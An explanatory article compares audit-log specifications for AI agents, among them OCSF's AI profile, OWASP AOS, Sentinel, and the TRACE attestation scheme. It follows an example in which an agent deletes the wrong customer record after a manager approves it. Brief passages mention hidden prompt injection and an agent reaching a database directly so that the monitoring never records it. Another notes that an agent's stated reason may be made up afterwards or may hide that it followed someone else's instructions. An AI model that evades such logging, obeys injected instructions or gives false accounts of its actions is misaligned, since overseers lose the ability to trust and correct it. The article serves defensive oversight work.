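AWS reports that version 1.8.0 of OCSF, released on 16 March 2026, includes an AI operation profile. A profile is a set of fields that a product can add to an existing type of event. This one adds a description of the model and a "message context". According to Tenzir's documentation of the schema, the message context contains the participant's role (such as user, tool or agent), the application, the service, a conversation identifier and the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

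Token counts can help analysts find an attack. VentureBeat gives the example of a customer support bot that suddenly receives far more input than usual, which could mean that somebody has fed it a large hidden prompt. An analyst could use the count to decide where to look, though it wouldn't show what the prompt contained.

A shortened record of the deletion could look like this:

```
{
  "time": 1796461560000,
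  "class_uid": 6003, "activity_id": 4, "type_uid": 600304,
  "actor": {"user": {"name": "maria"}},
  "api": {
    "operation": "delete_customer",
    "service": {"name": "customer-database"}
  },
  "message_context": {
    "ai_role_id": 4,
    "uid": "conversation-52",
    "application": {"name": "records-agent"}
  },
  "unmapped": {
    "arguments": {"customer_id": "C-1077"},
    "approved_by": "tom"
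  }
}
```

Class 6003 is API Activity, and activity 4 is a deletion. Maria's name goes in OCSF's ordinary user field. The "actor" object can also hold authorisations, with their outcome and any associated policies, so a vendor could use it to record that the policy allowed the deletion. OCSF has no obvious place for Tom's name, and neither the profile nor the message context has a field for the tool's arguments. This example puts both in "unmapped", where another vendor may name the fields differently.

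Vendors can even choose which class to file an event under. lmodel's *AiOperationProfile*, based on a development version of the schema, attaches the profile to three classes: API Activity, Datastore Activity and Process Activity. The first two both cover deletions, so a rule that searches only API Activity would miss a deletion that a vendor had filed under Datastore Activity.

OCSF's use of the word "agent" can also confuse newcomers. According to lmodel's *Agent*, the schema uses it for a sensor installed on a computer, such as the one in an EDR product. An analyst who searches the agent field for Maria's AI agent may instead find the sensor on her laptop.

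OWASP has tried to fill some of the gaps with its Agent Observability Standard (AOS). The examples in *AOS tracing with OCSF* include the tool, its arguments, the session and the agent's reasoning, such as "User requested customer information". But most of these details are in the "unmapped" field, and the user field contains the agent. In Maria's case, the record would show that the records agent deleted a customer, but it wouldn't mention her. The examples don't show an approval either.

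The AOS examples also give every tool call activity number 1, which in API Activity means creating something. If a vendor copied these examples when logging the deletion, the event's type number would be 600301, and a search for deletions under 600304 wouldn't find it. The examples are marked as version 1.0.0 of the schema and don't use the AI operation profile, so OWASP could correct them without changing the basic design of AOS.

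Joch, a small project for running agents, records approval requests and their results, as well as tool calls that a policy blocked. Joch's *OCSF Mapping* puts all of these in class 8001, while AOS puts its tool calls in class 6003. OCSF numbers its application classes from 6001, so Joch's choice doesn't follow the schema's own system. A SIEM could accept records from both products as OCSF and still need a translator to search them together.

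LangSmith, LangChain's platform for developing and monitoring agents, supplies an organisation's audit logs as OCSF API Activity events. LangChain's *Get audit logs* refers to OCSF 1.7.0, the last version without the AI operation profile. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise OCSF support without supporting the fields for AI.

### Microsoft's and Google's own records

Microsoft's SIEM, Sentinel, has a separate schema for agent events, with fields for the agent, the agent it contacts, the user, the tool and the "thought process". There would be separate fields for Maria, her agent and the delete tool, so the deletion would be easier to record in this schema than in OCSF. But the schema is only at version 0.1.0 and requires none of those fields. A record with little more than the time, the product and the schema's name would be valid.

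Microsoft hasn't fixed a list of event types either, on the grounds that agents can do too many things. As with ArcSight's old format, one product may write "delete" where another writes "record_removed". The schema has fields for model settings such as temperature, which controls how varied the model's answers are, but none for a policy, the tool's arguments or an approval, so a company couldn't use them to find out who let an agent delete a customer's record. The fields would be more useful to developers who want to improve a model's answers than to investigators.

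Anyone can write a translator into the schema Microsoft publishes, but only Microsoft decides what the next version contains, so it can add an approval field faster than a committee can. Sentinel customers would benefit immediately, but other vendors would have one more format to read.

Google's record for Workspace, its office software, is much shorter. The record, called *AgentAttributionInfo*, contains the agent's type, ID, name and owner. The owner's e-mail address is useful if somebody needs to switch the agent off, but the owner may not be the person who gave it the task. If the IT department owns the agent that Maria used, the record would name someone in IT.

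### TRACE's signed receipt

An administrator who controls a server can often change the records on it. A customer or regulator who doesn't trust that administrator needs some other evidence. TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, relies on confidential computing, a feature of some processors that protects a program's memory from the people who run the machine. It works roughly as follows:

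1. The processor starts the agent's software in a protected area and measures it by computing a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the software changes.
2. The software loads the firm's policy and computes a hash of that too.
3. As the agent works, the software lists its tool calls and computes a hash of the list.
4. A signed record ties these hashes to the processor's measurement. A verifier checks the signature and compares the software with an approved version.
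5. An entry in a public registry makes it hard to replace the record later without anyone noticing.

Adapted from the sample that TRACE provides, part of the record for the deletion could be:

```
{
  "subject": "spiffe://firm.example/agent/records",
  "runtime": {"platform": "amd-sev-snp", "measurement": "sha384:c9e4..."},
  "policy": {
    "bundle_hash": "sha256:b2c3...",
    "enforcement_mode": "enforce",
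    "version": "1.2.0"
  },
  "tool_transcript": {"hash": "sha256:d4e5...", "call_count": 1}
}
```

An auditor can see from the public registry that the agent made one tool call under version 1.2.0 of the policy, but not that the call deleted a customer's record. To show that, the firm has to keep the list of tool calls and give it to the auditor, who computes its hash and checks that it matches the one in the registry. This keeps customers' data out of the registry, but if the firm loses the list, no one can recover it from the hash.

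TRACE also can't make up for a bad policy. If version 1.2.0 allowed a deletion after any manager's click, the record would prove that the firm had enforced a rule that didn't protect Peter Berg.

The sample record includes a hash of the model, which a company can compute if it runs an open model on its own servers. Maria's firm couldn't compute the hash of a model it uses through a developer's cloud, so it would need evidence from the developer. The first version supports only certain Intel, AMD and NVIDIA server hardware, so it doesn't cover coding agents on ordinary laptops.

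TRACE came from OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing. The chip makers that support TRACE also gain if more customers want confidential computing hardware. On 25 August 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it would provide neutral governance for TRACE. It named AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi as developers along with OPAQUE, but TII (2026) describes Microsoft as a supporter and does not list it among the founders.

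It is less clear who will do the technical work. The foundation's announcement named the Coalition for Secure AI as the host, but according to a correction in Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, the foundation and OPAQUE had removed every mention of the coalition from their statements. Before the announcement, the project had planned to submit TRACE to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP.

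TRACE is a version 0.1 draft, with a warning that later versions may break developers' software. Its reference implementation enforces policies on MCP tool calls. The project's library was downloaded nearly 135,000 times in its first ten weeks, but this doesn't show how many companies use it, because automated systems often download the same library repeatedly.

### Which facts have a field

The table compares the specifications on the facts in the deletion example. The OpenTelemetry column describes its agent fields as they were before the move to the new repository. The OCSF column includes its general fields and the AI operation profile.

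| Fact | OpenTelemetry | OCSF | AOS examples | Sentinel | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Yes | As an application or service | Yes, as the user | Yes | Yes |
| Person it acts for | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Tool | Yes | As an API operation | Yes | Yes | Inside a hash |
| Arguments | Opt-in | No AI field | In "unmapped" | No separate field | Inside a hash |
| Approval | No | Outcome of an authorisation | No | No | No |
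| Policy applied | No | With an authorisation | No | No | Hash and version |
| Stated reason | No separate field | No AI field | In "unmapped" | Yes | No |

No column has everything, and all of them together still leave out Tom. OCSF's authorisation comes closest, but its outcome can be "allowed" whether an automatic check or a manager made the decision. An investigator would also want to know who decided, when, and what that person saw.

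An approval field would need to refer to the exact arguments. Suppose Tom's screen had shown C-1042 and the agent had then deleted C-1077. A record containing only "approved by Tom" would make the deletion look proper. If the approval included the tool's name and a hash of the arguments, software could compare them with the actual call and block the deletion. Tom would still have to notice if the screen showed the wrong number.

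### Where the specifications fit together

A firm could use most of these specifications for the same deletion. MCP would carry the request, and an OAuth token would identify Maria and the agent. OpenTelemetry would record how long each step took, and a shorter OCSF event would go to the firm's SIEM. TRACE could protect the list of tool calls against later changes. One of OWASP's examples shows how to connect the records by including one identifier for the whole trace and another for the span. An analyst who gets an alert could use these to open the detailed trace behind it.

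The specifications sometimes use different names for the same fact. The agent's identifier is "gen_ai.agent.id" in OpenTelemetry, "SrcAgentId" in Sentinel and "actor.user.uid" in OWASP's examples. Software can easily convert between these names, but it can't supply a fact that nobody recorded, such as an approval, so missing facts are a more serious problem than differing names.

OpenTelemetry and OCSF are the most likely of the competing specifications to converge. AWS reports that their maintainers have started working together to connect security records with the records engineers use to run software. The two specifications have different users, though. An engineer may want every model call, even the fast, harmless ones, while a security team may want only a deletion and the events around it. A shared set of names for the agent, the person, the tool and the approval would help both groups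 without forcing them to keep the same records.

### Sharing incidents and detection rules

Newer projects could make common records more valuable by helping companies learn from one another's incidents. One is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations, proposed on 4 August 2026. Companies would confidentially report incidents and near misses, and the exchange would turn them into guidance (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). It might also publish tests, detection rules and policies that software can read. Under the draft, no single vendor should be able to control the findings.

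SAFE was still a proposal in August, with an open call for others to help write its guidelines. It would cover some failures that the vulnerability list CVE handles badly. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told Muncaster that if an agent uses access an administrator gave it by mistake, there may be no software flaw to number and no patch to issue. Krell expects near misses to be the most useful reports, because companies rarely publish them. If Tom had noticed the wrong number and refused, Maria's firm could have reported that it nearly deleted the wrong customer.

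But the firm would have to spend time on a report that mainly helps others, as firms do when they share detailed threat intelligence. SAFE could reduce the work if companies' software could fill in the basic facts automatically, which would require a common schema.

Cisco's open-source rule language, Project Quarry, would also be more useful with common records. For example, a company might want an alert if an agent reads a message from outside the firm and then deletes a customer within ten minutes, unless a manager approved that deletion in between. To run this rule, the company needs records of the message, the deletion and the approval, and a way to link them. A shared rule language saves the company from rewriting the rule for each product only if the products' records also use the same names as the rule.

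### What an agent's record can't supply

An unaltered record can still be incomplete. Khare, who develops a tool for recording coding agents, points out that a hook can record only the events that the agent's software sends it, and an MCP proxy only the requests that pass through it. Chaining the records together, as Agentmetry does, can't reveal an event that the tool never received, such as a deletion the agent made by connecting directly to the database.

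Decisions not to act can also easily go unrecorded. If Tom had refused, the agent wouldn't have called the delete tool, and a system that records only tool calls wouldn't have recorded his refusal. A proposal on GitHub would add an event to existing AI spans for an action that a system considered and deliberately didn't take. Its proposer argues that auditors sometimes need proof of such a decision and that no standard event provides it.

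A record of Tom's click also doesn't show that he understood the question. The firm could store the text on his screen and how long he looked at it, which would help an investigator notice a manager who approves 50 requests a minute. The investigator would still have to judge whether Tom read this request carefully.

The agent's stated reason is the least reliable field. AOS and Sentinel both include it, but the model may write no reason, or one that played little part in its choice. Wang notes that OpenTelemetry's spans don't expose a model's private reasoning either. If the model didn't write down why it chose C-1077, no record format can recover the reason afterwards.

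For an investigator, the arguments and the approval are therefore better evidence than the agent's explanation. The customer number C-1077 shows which record the agent asked the tool to delete. A sentence such as "I chose the customer who wrote to us" might be an honest mistake, an explanation the model made up afterwards, or an attempt to hide that it was following someone else's instructions.
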